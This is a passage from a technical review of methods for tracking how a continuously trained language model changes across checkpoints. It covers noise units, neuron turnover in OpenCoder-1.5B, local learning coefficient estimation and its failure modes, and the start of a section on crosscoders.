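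The last substitute is a standard from outside the training run, such as the trigonometric method for modular addition. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) uses another for OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code with about 1.5 billion weights. After the words `for x` in Python, several continuations are legal, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. A predictor that knew only how often each continuation occurred in the test prompts would have a loss of 0.571 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). The model's loss there was 0.55 to 0.59, which shows, without a later checkpoint, that it had essentially nothing left to learn at that position. Such standards exist only for functions that somebody already understands. They can also fail to reveal internal change, because a model can match the standard for a trillion tokens while the neurons that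 compute the function change.

### How small steps add up

Suppose 1,000 neurons carry some function, and each update replaces 5 per cent of them. Every version then overlaps by 95 per cent with the one before. If the losses are independent, meaning that original members are as likely to drop out as newcomers and none comes back, the share of the original set left after $k$ updates is

$$0.95^k$$

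If each neuron has a 95 per cent chance of staying unchanged in each update, about 77 per cent of the original neurons remain after five updates, 60 per cent after ten and 36 per cent after twenty. Comparing each version only with the previous one would show about 95 per cent unchanged every time and miss this cumulative loss.

Independence is a strong assumption. If each update replaced the same 50 neurons and left the other 950 alone, the overlap with the original would still be 95 per cent after twenty updates. If each update removed only original neurons, none would remain. Overlaps between neighbouring versions are therefore compatible with almost any amount of accumulated drift, so the analyst has to compare the new version directly with the original.

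OpenCoder-1.5B lies between these extremes. Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron dropped out of a set that carried some piece of Python, and in 57 per cent of them the neuron returned to the same set at a later checkpoint. Only 17 per cent of comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, entered it later. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Losses in this model are therefore not independent, and the formula would overstate how permanent they are. But whole sets did not return to an earlier state. For 167 of 169 pieces of Python, each checkpoint's closest match was an immediate neighbour. Wilam concludes that a lasting pool of neurons can carry each piece and that the set in use is a changing sample from that pool. Only a panel could reveal this, because comparison with an anchor shows a falling overlap and comparison between neighbours shows a steady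 trickle of losses.

### Measuring the same version twice

A noise unit is the difference between two measurements of the same checkpoint. Kaplan sampled every version of a model twice, independently, on the same questions. On questions about whether the model seeks more resources or access than it needs, two samples from one version typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two releases is expected on that test even if nothing changed. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 versions, as chance would predict, so the test did not produce spurious drift. When Kaplan finds no drift between two different versions, the result includes a bound on how much drift could have gone undetected, which is far more useful to a reader than "no change".

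*Beyond the Mean* (2026) expresses change in units of noise using the Reliable Change Index, a formula from clinical psychology that divides the observed change by the standard error of the difference between two readings. A ratio above 1.96 counts as reliable. Because both readings are noisy, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one reading. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.70 points from run to run, two single runs must differ by about 1.9 points for the change to count as reliable.

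The unit of noise differs between models. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count objects in images, repeats every measurement three times and finds standard deviations from 0.19 to 2.47 points across models and conditions. An update can make a model noisier, so the analyst should measure the noise again for each version. Scores can also vary with the server. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The analyst should therefore keep the anchor's weights and measure the anchor again alongside each new version. Reusing stored scores would save compute, but a change of server could then look like a change in the model.

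For internal measurements, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes the method behind the OpenCoder study. For each construct, a single piece of the Python language such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`, a program generates 720 prompts that use it and 720 in which the same word appears in another role, such as inside a comment. For each of the model's 147,456 neurons (units in its feed-forward layers), Wilam calculates the difference in average activation between the two sets and divides it by how much that neuron normally varies on ordinary code. The construct's carriers are the 5 per cent of neurons (7,373) that respond most to it.

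The program then regenerates all the prompts with the same basic structures but new names and surrounding code, and Wilam derives a second set of carriers. The two sets overlap by about 84 per cent in the trained model and 28 per cent in a network with random weights. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 5 per cent. The noise unit for membership is the remaining 16 per cent, so an 84 per cent overlap between two checkpoints' carriers is no sign that anything changed.

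This makes it even riskier to multiply the overlaps between neighbouring versions. If a model had not changed, an analyst who multiplied twenty overlaps of 84 per cent would still conclude that 3 per cent of the original carriers remained.

The unit measures only the effect of surface details, because both sets of prompts share the same eight basic structures per construct. When Wilam used it to correct agreement scores for noise, the corrected scores exceeded 1, which is impossible, for about 150 of 188 constructs. Wilam therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling the structures. Changing the mix of prompts moved a construct's readings by a median of 2.3 noise units, so a probe set has to stay the same from version to version. The unit also doesn't capture the bouncing of the weights, because both measurements use exactly the same weights. An analyst reading unannealed checkpoints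 needs a second measure for that, such as the spread across several short continuations of training.

### Two trillion tokens of OpenCoder-1.5B

Among published studies, the OpenCoder study comes closest to tracking a model that never finishes training. The learning rate was constant throughout the main run, and Wilam examined 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first twenty are 1,000 steps apart, and each of the other fifteen comes after 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before. Wilam followed 169 constructs, after excluding those that the model's tokenizer splits inconsistently. Before examining the checkpoints, Wilam predicted in writing that the carriers of most constructs would stop changing before the last checkpoint.

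Behaviour settled first. Sixteen of the constructs have positions where the grammar decides what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. There are 24 series of loss measurements at these positions. The loss fell in 15 of them over the first 84 billion tokens, or 4 per cent of training. Over the rest of training, it was flat in 20, rose in 4 and fell in none.

The model's reliance on its carriers kept growing. Wilam set the carriers' activations to zero, measured how much the loss at those positions rose, and subtracted the average rise caused by removing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An increase of 0.40 nats means that the model gives the right token about two thirds of the probability it gave before. The intervals are wide (0.10 to 0.70 at the end) because there are only sixteen constructs.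 The evidence is good for the group but weak for any single construct, since only eight constructs had carriers whose removal raised the loss more than removing any of 320 random sets did.

The set of carriers was still changing for all 169 constructs at the last checkpoint. But the share of carriers replaced over a fixed gap, after subtracting the 16 per cent noise, fell over time.

| Gap between the two checkpoints | First reading | Last reading |
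|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (first 84 billion tokens only) | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 steps (after 84 billion) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 steps (after 84 billion) | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Some of the change over 1,000 steps may be bouncing, but late in training the longer gap still shows more change than the shorter one, which bouncing alone would not produce. At the end of training, Wilam could not detect more damage from removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens than from removing random neurons, so other neurons had taken over their role. Wilam also cites an earlier study of a different model, OLMo-7B, in which the neurons that mattered most for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10 per cent between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, so the pattern is probably not specific to one run.

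To check whether the detection rule could find a settling if one existed, Wilam inserted artificial settlings into the measured curves at five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The rule found abrupt settlings in over 99 per cent of trials at every point, and reported none in 338 unaltered curves. It found nearly all gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion, because those were still under way when the record ended. Three quarters of the training tokens come after 500 billion, so the study cannot exclude a late, gradual settling. In this record, the run had to reach somewhere between two and four times the token count of a gradual settling before the rule could find it. If a model never finishes training, the rule will always miss its most recent gradual settlings.

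OpenCoder also has an annealing branch, which runs from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens. Measured over equal numbers of steps, carrier change slowed there for all 169 constructs. The lower learning rate could explain the slowdown, but so could the data mix, which changed at the same time. The branch is also too short for Wilam to date anything within it.

Wilam considers five possible causes of the turnover. One is diffusion, in which noise in the gradient keeps pushing the weights along directions that do not affect the loss. A mathematical result for two-layer networks predicts this, with a steady speed at a constant learning rate and slower change for inputs that the network often sees. The weight changes did look partly random, but the turnover slowed even at a constant learning rate, and the carriers of common constructs changed just as fast as those of rare ones. A second possible cause,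 with weak support, is displacement, in which newly learned constructs take over the neurons. Constructs turned over slightly more when other constructs' sets were growing, but the correlation was 0.09, and neurons that served many constructs turned over least, the opposite of what competition would predict.

Wilam also tested whether neurons branch out, gradually taking on related constructs while losing their own. The first results seemed to support this, but the effect disappeared after a correction for words that the test prompts shared. The best-supported explanation is that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and training drifts among them. This would explain why the loss stays stable, why some neurons return and why the weights moved much less over long gaps than they would in a free random walk. The remaining candidate is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly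 at each step. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the weights in the one layer Wilam examined grew by more than 80 per cent, though OpenCoder's developers did not publish their weight decay setting.

Diffusion and equivalent implementations may be one process, in which noise moves the weights within a region where every point works equally well. Nothing in the record explains why that region seems to shrink while the learning rate stays constant. Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

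Whatever the cause, neurons were routinely replaced throughout this model's training. An alarm that compared the turnover in a new release with the usual turnover over the same number of steps would be more useful than one triggered by any change in a function's neurons, which would have gone off at every checkpoint.

### Four errors to check for

Wilam reports four measurement errors, each of which initially produced a false result. They make a good checklist.

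1. **Are the gaps the same?** Wilam first counted a construct as settled once it kept at least 70 per cent of its carriers between a checkpoint and a partner with 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. Twelve constructs appeared to settle together at 1.527 trillion tokens. Near the end of the record only the closest partners were left, and closer partners always look more alike. One construct kept 61 per cent of its carriers when compared with a more distant partner and 72 per cent with a nearer one, at the same checkpoint. It was settled or unsettled depending on the partner.
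2. **Did anyone see the change happen?** On the short annealing branch nearly every reading was above the threshold from the start, so all 169 constructs appeared to have settled at its first checkpoint. Wilam now requires at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing and at least two after it.
3. **Has the yardstick changed?** Wilam had measured the strength of each construct's response relative to the neurons' normal variation, and it seemed to grow for 144 constructs. The normal variation had shrunk during training. In raw units the response fell for 148.
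4. **Does the rate assume that change is proportional to time?** An early draft divided the change between distant checkpoints by the number of steps between them and concluded that the rate was roughly constant. Turnover rises quickly over short gaps and then levels off, so this division understates the rate over long gaps. Measured at fixed gaps, the rate was falling.

The false settling in the first item is especially dangerous when training never ends. In a finished record, only the last few checkpoints lack distant later checkpoints to compare against. With a live model, the newest checkpoint is always the end of the record, so the error can recur with every release. If the rule requires two later checkpoints, the newest date it can confirm is two checkpoints old, and any report on the latest version should state that delay.

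### How often to save

Saving more often helps only while neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than one unit of noise. Below that, extra checkpoints only add storage. Wilam found a difference of 8.6 units between the first two OpenCoder checkpoints and 3.6 units by 84 billion tokens, where checkpoints were still 1,000 steps apart. Both differences are well above one unit, so the saving schedule, rather than the measurement, limited how precisely Wilam could date a change.

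Spacing checkpoints more closely can also change the results. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, subtracts each checkpoint from the next and breaks these updates down into modes, directions along which many weights move together, then ranks the modes by their effect on the model's output. In a toy transformer trained on an induction task, two modes accounted for 90 per cent of the effect when checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and an average of three did when they were 100 steps apart. The number of modes was nearly stable, but their identity depended on how often the weights were saved: the spaces spanned by the five leading modes under the two schedules had an overlap of only 0.53, where 1 means identical. In Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million weights, the number of modes also changed, rising from 13 to 21 when Honarvar used 101 checkpoints instead of 51.

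Honarvar computes the modes from the complete record, so every new checkpoint changes all of them. Honarvar suggests developing a version that updates as training proceeds. Until one exists, the method is better suited to analyzing a finished stretch of training than to following a model that is still training.

By the end of the OpenCoder record, neighbouring checkpoints were 91,000 steps apart, and Wilam could not measure change over 1,000 steps at any point after 84 billion tokens. A developer can avoid this without using more training compute by saving a second checkpoint a fixed number of steps after each regular one, and perhaps a third further on. Each pair then gives one measurement of short-term change over the same gap, and the regular checkpoints can still be compared with the anchor and with one another.

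## Estimating the local learning coefficient on a model that keeps moving

A noise unit lets an analyst judge whether two readings differ, but this doesn't help if the readings are wrong. LLC readings are especially prone to error on an open-ended trajectory, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss.

### What the coefficient measures

Start at a local minimum and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss there. Call the volume of that set $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

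$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this law from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. They also express the LLC in bits. When the tolerance is small, specifying weights that meet it takes about $\lambda$ more bits each time the tolerance is halved.

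For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, a tolerance of 0.01 admits weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.0001 admits weights between −0.01 and 0.01. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the interval by a factor of 10, or $100^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the same cut shrinks the interval only from ±0.32 to ±0.1, a factor of $100^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC, and the contributions of independent weights add.

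| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| $aw_1^2 + bw_2^2 + cw_3^2$, for any positive $a$, $b$, $c$ | 3/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with a third weight unused | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ | 1 |
| $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 1/4 |

A purely quadratic minimum in $d$ weights therefore has an LLC of $d/2$, however steep or shallow it is. The sharpening that researchers have observed when the learning rate decays thus need not change the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with curvature statistics in a second, smaller transformer of about 50,000 weights, which they trained on regression problems. The curvature statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries that the LLC curve showed.

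### The estimator and the sampling loop

Nobody can compute the volume for a real network. Researchers instead sample weights near the checkpoint $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The average runs over weights drawn from a localised posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

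Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly sampling is biased towards low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back towards the checkpoint.

The one-weight bowl shows why this recovers the LLC. Let the loss be $kw^2/2$, where $k$ is the curvature, and leave out the tether. The sampled weights then follow a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta k)$, so the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 whatever the curvature. With the tether, the answer becomes

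$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta k}{n\beta k + \gamma}$$

A direction much steeper than $\gamma/n\beta$ adds nearly one half to the estimate, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing. In practice the estimator counts the directions that are steep compared with the tether, so the estimate depends on its settings.

The sampler is usually SGLD, a noisy form of gradient descent. For one checkpoint the loop goes as follows.

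1. Copy the checkpoint's weights and compute the loss there.
2. Draw a random batch of data and compute the gradient of its loss, $\nabla L_m$, at the current weights.
3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w = -\frac{a}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\right) + \text{noise}$$
where $a$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $a$ for every weight.
4. Record the batch loss, which the gradient computation has already produced.
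5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps. This sequence is a chain. Discard its early part if the loss was still climbing away from the starting point.
6. Run several chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their language model, on batches of 100 texts. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

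### Choosing the settings

On theoretical grounds, Watanabe recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$. With a large dataset this makes $n\beta$ very large, so the step size has to shrink, the gradient term dominates the noise and the chain explores slowly. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with the batch size $m$ and set $n\beta = m/\log m$, which is about 22 for batches of 100. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing $n\beta$. A larger value keeps the sampler closer to the checkpoint and reduces bias, but the weights move less and the estimate gets noisier. If the value is too small, the chain may cross into another basin.

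The step size should be just large enough for the estimate to level off within each chain. Too large a step inflates the estimate even before any visible failure. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Yingjia Cai, 2026) gives the exact size of this error for a one-weight quadratic loss whose true LLC is 0.5. At step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, in units scaled by $n\beta$, the estimator returns 0.526 and 0.556. The localisation should be as weak as possible without letting the chain drift to better weights.

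Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate against the number of steps to catch the usual failures.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate explodes, or the loss spikes | The step is too large for the steepest directions | Reduce the step size or $n\beta$ |
| The estimate is still rising when the chain ends | The step is too small or the chain too short | Increase the step size or lengthen the chain |
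| The sampled loss falls below the checkpoint's loss | The chain has escaped to better weights | Strengthen the localisation, and check whether the checkpoint is near a minimum at all |

They also reset the random seed before every checkpoint, so that each one gets the same batches and the same injected noise. This smooths the curve without altering its overall shape. However, rerunning a checkpoint with the same seed returns the same number, which would give a noise unit of zero. An analyst should keep the common seed for the curve and rerun a few checkpoints with different seeds to find the noise unit. In the regression model, different seeds gave estimates with a standard deviation of 4.2 on average, far less than the spread between individual chains. In the language model, the estimates were noisy late in training, which is most of an open-ended run, and Hoogland and colleagues declined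 to draw conclusions from the extra structure they saw there.

### Which sampler to use

A well-behaved chain can still give the wrong LLC, and for most networks nobody knows the true value to check it against. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices, and their exact LLCs are known.

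SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, gave the best results. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly, which matters most for tracking. Its failures are also easy to notice, because above a certain step size it returns invalid numbers or values far above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong value. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same contrast when they followed attention heads through the training of a four-layer transformer. Later work, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), uses a preconditioned sampler of this kind.

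They found that the samplers' errors depended on how degenerate the weights were. Plain SGLD was accurate at ordinary minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones, while the preconditioned sampler gave values that were too high at ordinary minima. If training moves a model from one kind of region to the other, the error changes along with the LLC and distorts its curve over time. There is also no proof that any of these samplers converges on such losses. The existing proofs assume that the gradient grows slowly away from a minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails in a deep linear network.

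### A checkpoint on a slope

All of these checks assume that the weights are at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that strong localisation gave them stable values elsewhere, because a chain that starts on a slope should run downhill. They called explaining this an "interesting open problem" and suggested that the estimator may be measuring a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point.

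Cai calculated what happens on the simplest slope, a tilted plane. Write $t$ for $n\beta$ and $h$ for the radius of the tether, so that $\gamma = 1/h^2$. (In the earlier bowl, $h$ stood for curvature, which is $k$ here.) If the weights move by $x$ from the checkpoint, the loss changes by $g \cdot x$, where $g$ is the gradient. The sampler draws $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-t\,g\cdot x - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x + th^2g\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

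This is a bell curve with spread $h$ in every direction, but its centre has moved downhill from the checkpoint to $-th^2g$. The average change in loss is $g \cdot (-th^2g) = -th^2\|g\|^2$. Multiplying by $t$ gives the usual estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = -t^2h^2\|g\|^2$$

A second estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019, multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by $t^2$. As $t$ grows, its estimate at a minimum of the loss approaches the same LLC. On the plane the loss varies as $g\cdot x$, with variance $h^2\|g\|^2$, so this estimator returns $+t^2h^2\|g\|^2$. With $t = 30$, $h = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 0.5, the first estimator gives −2.25 and the second gives +2.25. Doubling the radius changes these to −9 and +9. The plane has no minimum and no curvature, so all of these values come from the slope and the settings. Hoogland and colleagues report similar settings for their language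 model, with $t \approx 22$ and a localisation strength of 100, which is a radius of 0.1.

The loss surface at a real checkpoint has both slope and curvature. The one-weight bowl with $k = 1$ and gradient noise of size 1 has a true LLC of 0.5. For a weight bouncing at a constant learning rate, the same integral gives these average estimates at $t = 30$.

| Position of the checkpoint | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 1$ |
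|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the bottom | 0.115 | 0.484 |
| Bouncing at a learning rate of 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Bouncing at a learning rate of 0.1 | −0.207 | −0.305 |

With a loose tether, the sampler settles at an average extra loss of $1/(2t)$, or 0.017. At the high learning rate, bouncing has already left the weight at an average extra loss of 0.026, so the loss falls during sampling, which gives the negative values. At the low learning rate, the weight starts at 0.0025 and the loss rises, as the method requires.

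Tightening the tether doesn't solve the problem. For a small radius, the usual estimate is approximately

$$\frac{th^2}{2}\,(\text{total curvature}) - t^2h^2\|g\|^2$$

Both terms shrink with $h^2$, so a tight tether gives small, steady numbers without reducing the slope's share of them. Stability under strong localisation is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. Lowering $t$ reduces the slope's share, but it also lets the chain move further from the checkpoint. It is better to start nearer the bottom. In the bowl, averaging ten well-separated checkpoints from the high-rate run raises the tight-tether estimate from −0.207 to 0.083, and annealing to 0.01 gives about the same result. An annealed fork also starts near the bottom, but it may have moved to a sharper region during annealing.

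An analyst who has only the raw checkpoint should at least report the gradient's length beside the LLC. Squaring the gradient from one small batch overstates the length because it also squares the batch noise. Cai avoids this error by using the gradient over the full training set. For a language model, taking the dot product of the gradients from two independent large batches also avoids it.

The slope also complicates one of the better-known LLC results. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings and found that a higher learning rate, a smaller batch and more momentum each gave a lower LLC. They interpret this as training noise steering the network towards simpler solutions. But in the bowl, a higher learning rate lowers the estimate even though the true LLC stays at 0.5. Their interpretation may well be right, because most of their training losses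 collapsed to zero, which leaves little slope by the end. A language model's loss does not collapse like that, so a drop in its estimated LLC after a rise in the learning rate could come from a simpler solution or from the slope.

### Estimating from the spread of the losses

One advantage of Imai's variance estimator for a moving model is that it doesn't require subtracting the loss at a minimum the model has not reached. Its weakness is batch noise. When an analyst measures each sampled set of weights on a different small batch, the losses vary with both the weights and the batches, and the estimator multiplies both sources of variance by $t^2$.

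Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), separates the two. At each retained step of the chain it evaluates the same weights on $N$ fresh batches. The spread among those batches can only be noise, because the weights are identical. If $\bar L_i$ is the average loss at step $i$ and $s_i^2$ the variance among its $N$ batches, the estimate is

$$t^2\left(\text{variance of the } \bar L_i - \text{average of } s_i^2/N\right)$$

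Cai proves that the corrected variance estimate is right on average for the path the chain took, provided that the evaluation batches are not used to update the chain. This rules out the usual shortcut of reusing the batch losses from the gradient computation. In a test on a quadratic loss with a target of 0.55, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected estimate was 0.58.

Cai then trained five small networks for 100 epochs (passes through the data) to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and applied several estimators to the same chains. The results are averages over the five networks.

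| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, minus the checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Usual, minus the lowest loss sampled at the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, noise-corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate was negative until epoch 8, as the slope calculation predicts. Subtracting a loss measured at the final checkpoint avoids that, but the estimate then includes all the progress the network made later, and an open-ended model has no final checkpoint. The corrected variance estimate reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in every network and then rose by 28 to 39 per cent, while the uncorrected one kept falling. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected value, and this share changed enough over training to hide the rise.

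To check that the turn did not depend on the tether, Cai repeated the measurement at four radii, giving 20 combinations of network and radius. The early fall appeared in all 20 and the later rise in 19. Removing batch noise does not remove the effect of the slope, however, and when Cai subtracted the part of each loss change that the gradient alone would produce, the later rise remained in only 3 of the 20. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a stated radius, not as an LLC. The turn seems to be real, but it is not yet known whether it reflects a change in degeneracy. For a model in continuous training, it is worth plotting the corrected estimate next to the usual one on raw checkpoints and treating any disagreement as a warning about both.

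### Making every checkpoint a minimum

Another way to avoid the slope is to change the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) replaces the loss on real text with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is zero when the weights haven't moved, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the new loss. In the bowl, if the curvature is the same everywhere, all three rows of the $h = 0.1$ column would be 0.115.

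Ji and colleagues' version of the LLC describes how many nearby weights behave like the checkpoint, including its mistakes, whereas the ordinary LLC describes how many predict the data about as well as the checkpoint does. Their version may be more useful for following a model's internal organisation, and it requires no annealing.

They tried it on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a task in which the model must close nested brackets. They separately identified the circuit responsible for the task, using interventions such as deleting a component's output. Then they measured the local geometry around each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, letting the weights move only as long as the predictions stayed the same.

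Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so total curvature is a poor guide to which component is changing. A count of constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The results so far are encouraging for measuring geometry at scale but only modest for locating a mechanism by geometry alone.

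### Keeping the settings and the data fixed

Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings with a sweep at the final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the chain diverge at earlier checkpoints. When training is open-ended, the analyst can sweep only at the newest checkpoint, and the settings may fail at later ones. Annealed forks are a particular risk because, if the fork is sharper than the raw checkpoint, a step size that suited the raw checkpoint can make the chain diverge.

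Changing the settings changes what the estimator counts, so estimates made under different settings should not be joined into one curve. When a change becomes unavoidable, the analyst should measure several old checkpoints, including the fixed anchor, under both the old and new settings. A setting can also vary when the rule for choosing it stays fixed. Cai scales the tether's radius with the typical size of the checkpoint's weights, so the radius grows if the weights do. That may be sensible, but the plot should then show the radius.

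The data matter just as much, because the LLC depends on the distribution of text used to compute the loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two refined versions of the LLC. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on any text the analyst chooses, so the sampling loop draws its batches from that text. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, so the loop cancels any part of each step that would change other weights.

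Wang and colleagues applied both to a two-layer transformer like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' study. Heads with the same function had similar LLC curves throughout training, and a clustering algorithm using only these curves sorted the heads by type. The two induction heads ended with almost identical values on the pretraining text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and deleting it did mostly harm predictions involving punctuation and syntax. They trust the order of such estimates more than their absolute size, since nobody knows the true values.

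To stop a change of training mix from looking like a change in the model, an analyst should keep one fixed sample of text for the whole history and, when the mix changes, measure the last checkpoint before the change on both the old and the new mix. The difference between those two readings comes only from the data. (Susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data, build on the same dependence.)

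In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its data change as the model changes. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove that the LLC still governs the idealised learner when the data come from a succession of different policies, provided that each example is weighted to correct for the policy that produced it. They also recommend estimating the LLC under one fixed loss when comparing models trained under different settings.

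They trained an agent to find cheese in a small grid. Its strategy passed through three phases, with LLC estimates of 28, 126 and 329, averaged over 25 runs. In the last phase, the estimate drifted down while the agent's behaviour barely changed, so a falling LLC doesn't necessarily mean the agent has lost an ability.

Using one fixed loss works in the grid because the best strategies are the same under all the settings compared, which may not hold for language data. After the data mix changes, a model that has settled on the new text may have a nonzero gradient on the old text's loss, even after careful annealing. Using a fixed text sample keeps the loss the same across checkpoints but can bring back the slope error. This is another reason to report the gradient on that sample or to use Ji and colleagues' divergence.

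### Cost and the largest models

Hoogland and colleagues needed around 200 hours on one A100 GPU to estimate the LLC at all the checkpoints of their language model, which has only about 3 million weights. A one-layer version took about 125 hours. For repeat runs they used fewer chains and needed only about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI chip, so most of the computing time depends on how precise the estimates need to be.

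Token counts make the method look more practical for a large model than extrapolating from those hours does. Twenty chains of 200 steps, on batches of 100 texts with 1,024 tokens each, process about 410 million tokens per checkpoint. Each step needs about as much computation as a training step on the same batch. An annealed fork of LLM-jp-4 used about 210 billion tokens, roughly 500 times as many. Measuring each of 144 components separately would take about 59 billion tokens, which removes most of that advantage. Long chains would too, and nobody has established that 200 steps are enough in a model with billions of weights. Cai's correction also takes a lot of computation at its published settings, which evaluate 32,768 images at each step, compared with 1,024 for the gradient.

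By late 2026, the largest applications were to models a few thousand times bigger than the one Hoogland and colleagues studied. Ji and colleagues cite work that applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion. The largest tests against known answers used linear networks with about 100 million weights.

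Ji and colleagues also report a problem with the standard estimator in Pythia-1B. Under the usual localisation, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the original model. When they strengthened the localisation enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected almost nothing but the localisation itself. Anyone measuring a model of this size should check that the sampled models' predictions match the checkpoint's before relying on the estimate. Even where the estimate is sound, Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

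## Tracking features across versions with crosscoders

Crosscoders are the main tool for finding which concepts a model gained or lost between two releases. The LLC can show only that something changed.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is the dictionary, and each direction is a feature's decoder vector. The sparse code contains one weight for each direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the weights are zero for any given token.

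An analyst could train one sparse autoencoder per checkpoint, but the same feature would have a different number in each. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this. An analyst can train one crosscoder on several checkpoints of the same model.

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer.
2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's own encoder matrix and add up the results.
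3. Set the weak entries to zero. What remains is one sparse code for the token, which all the checkpoints share.
4. Multiply the code by each checkpoint's own decoder matrix to rebuild that checkpoint's activations.
5. Adjust all the matrices to lower the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and repeat on new text.

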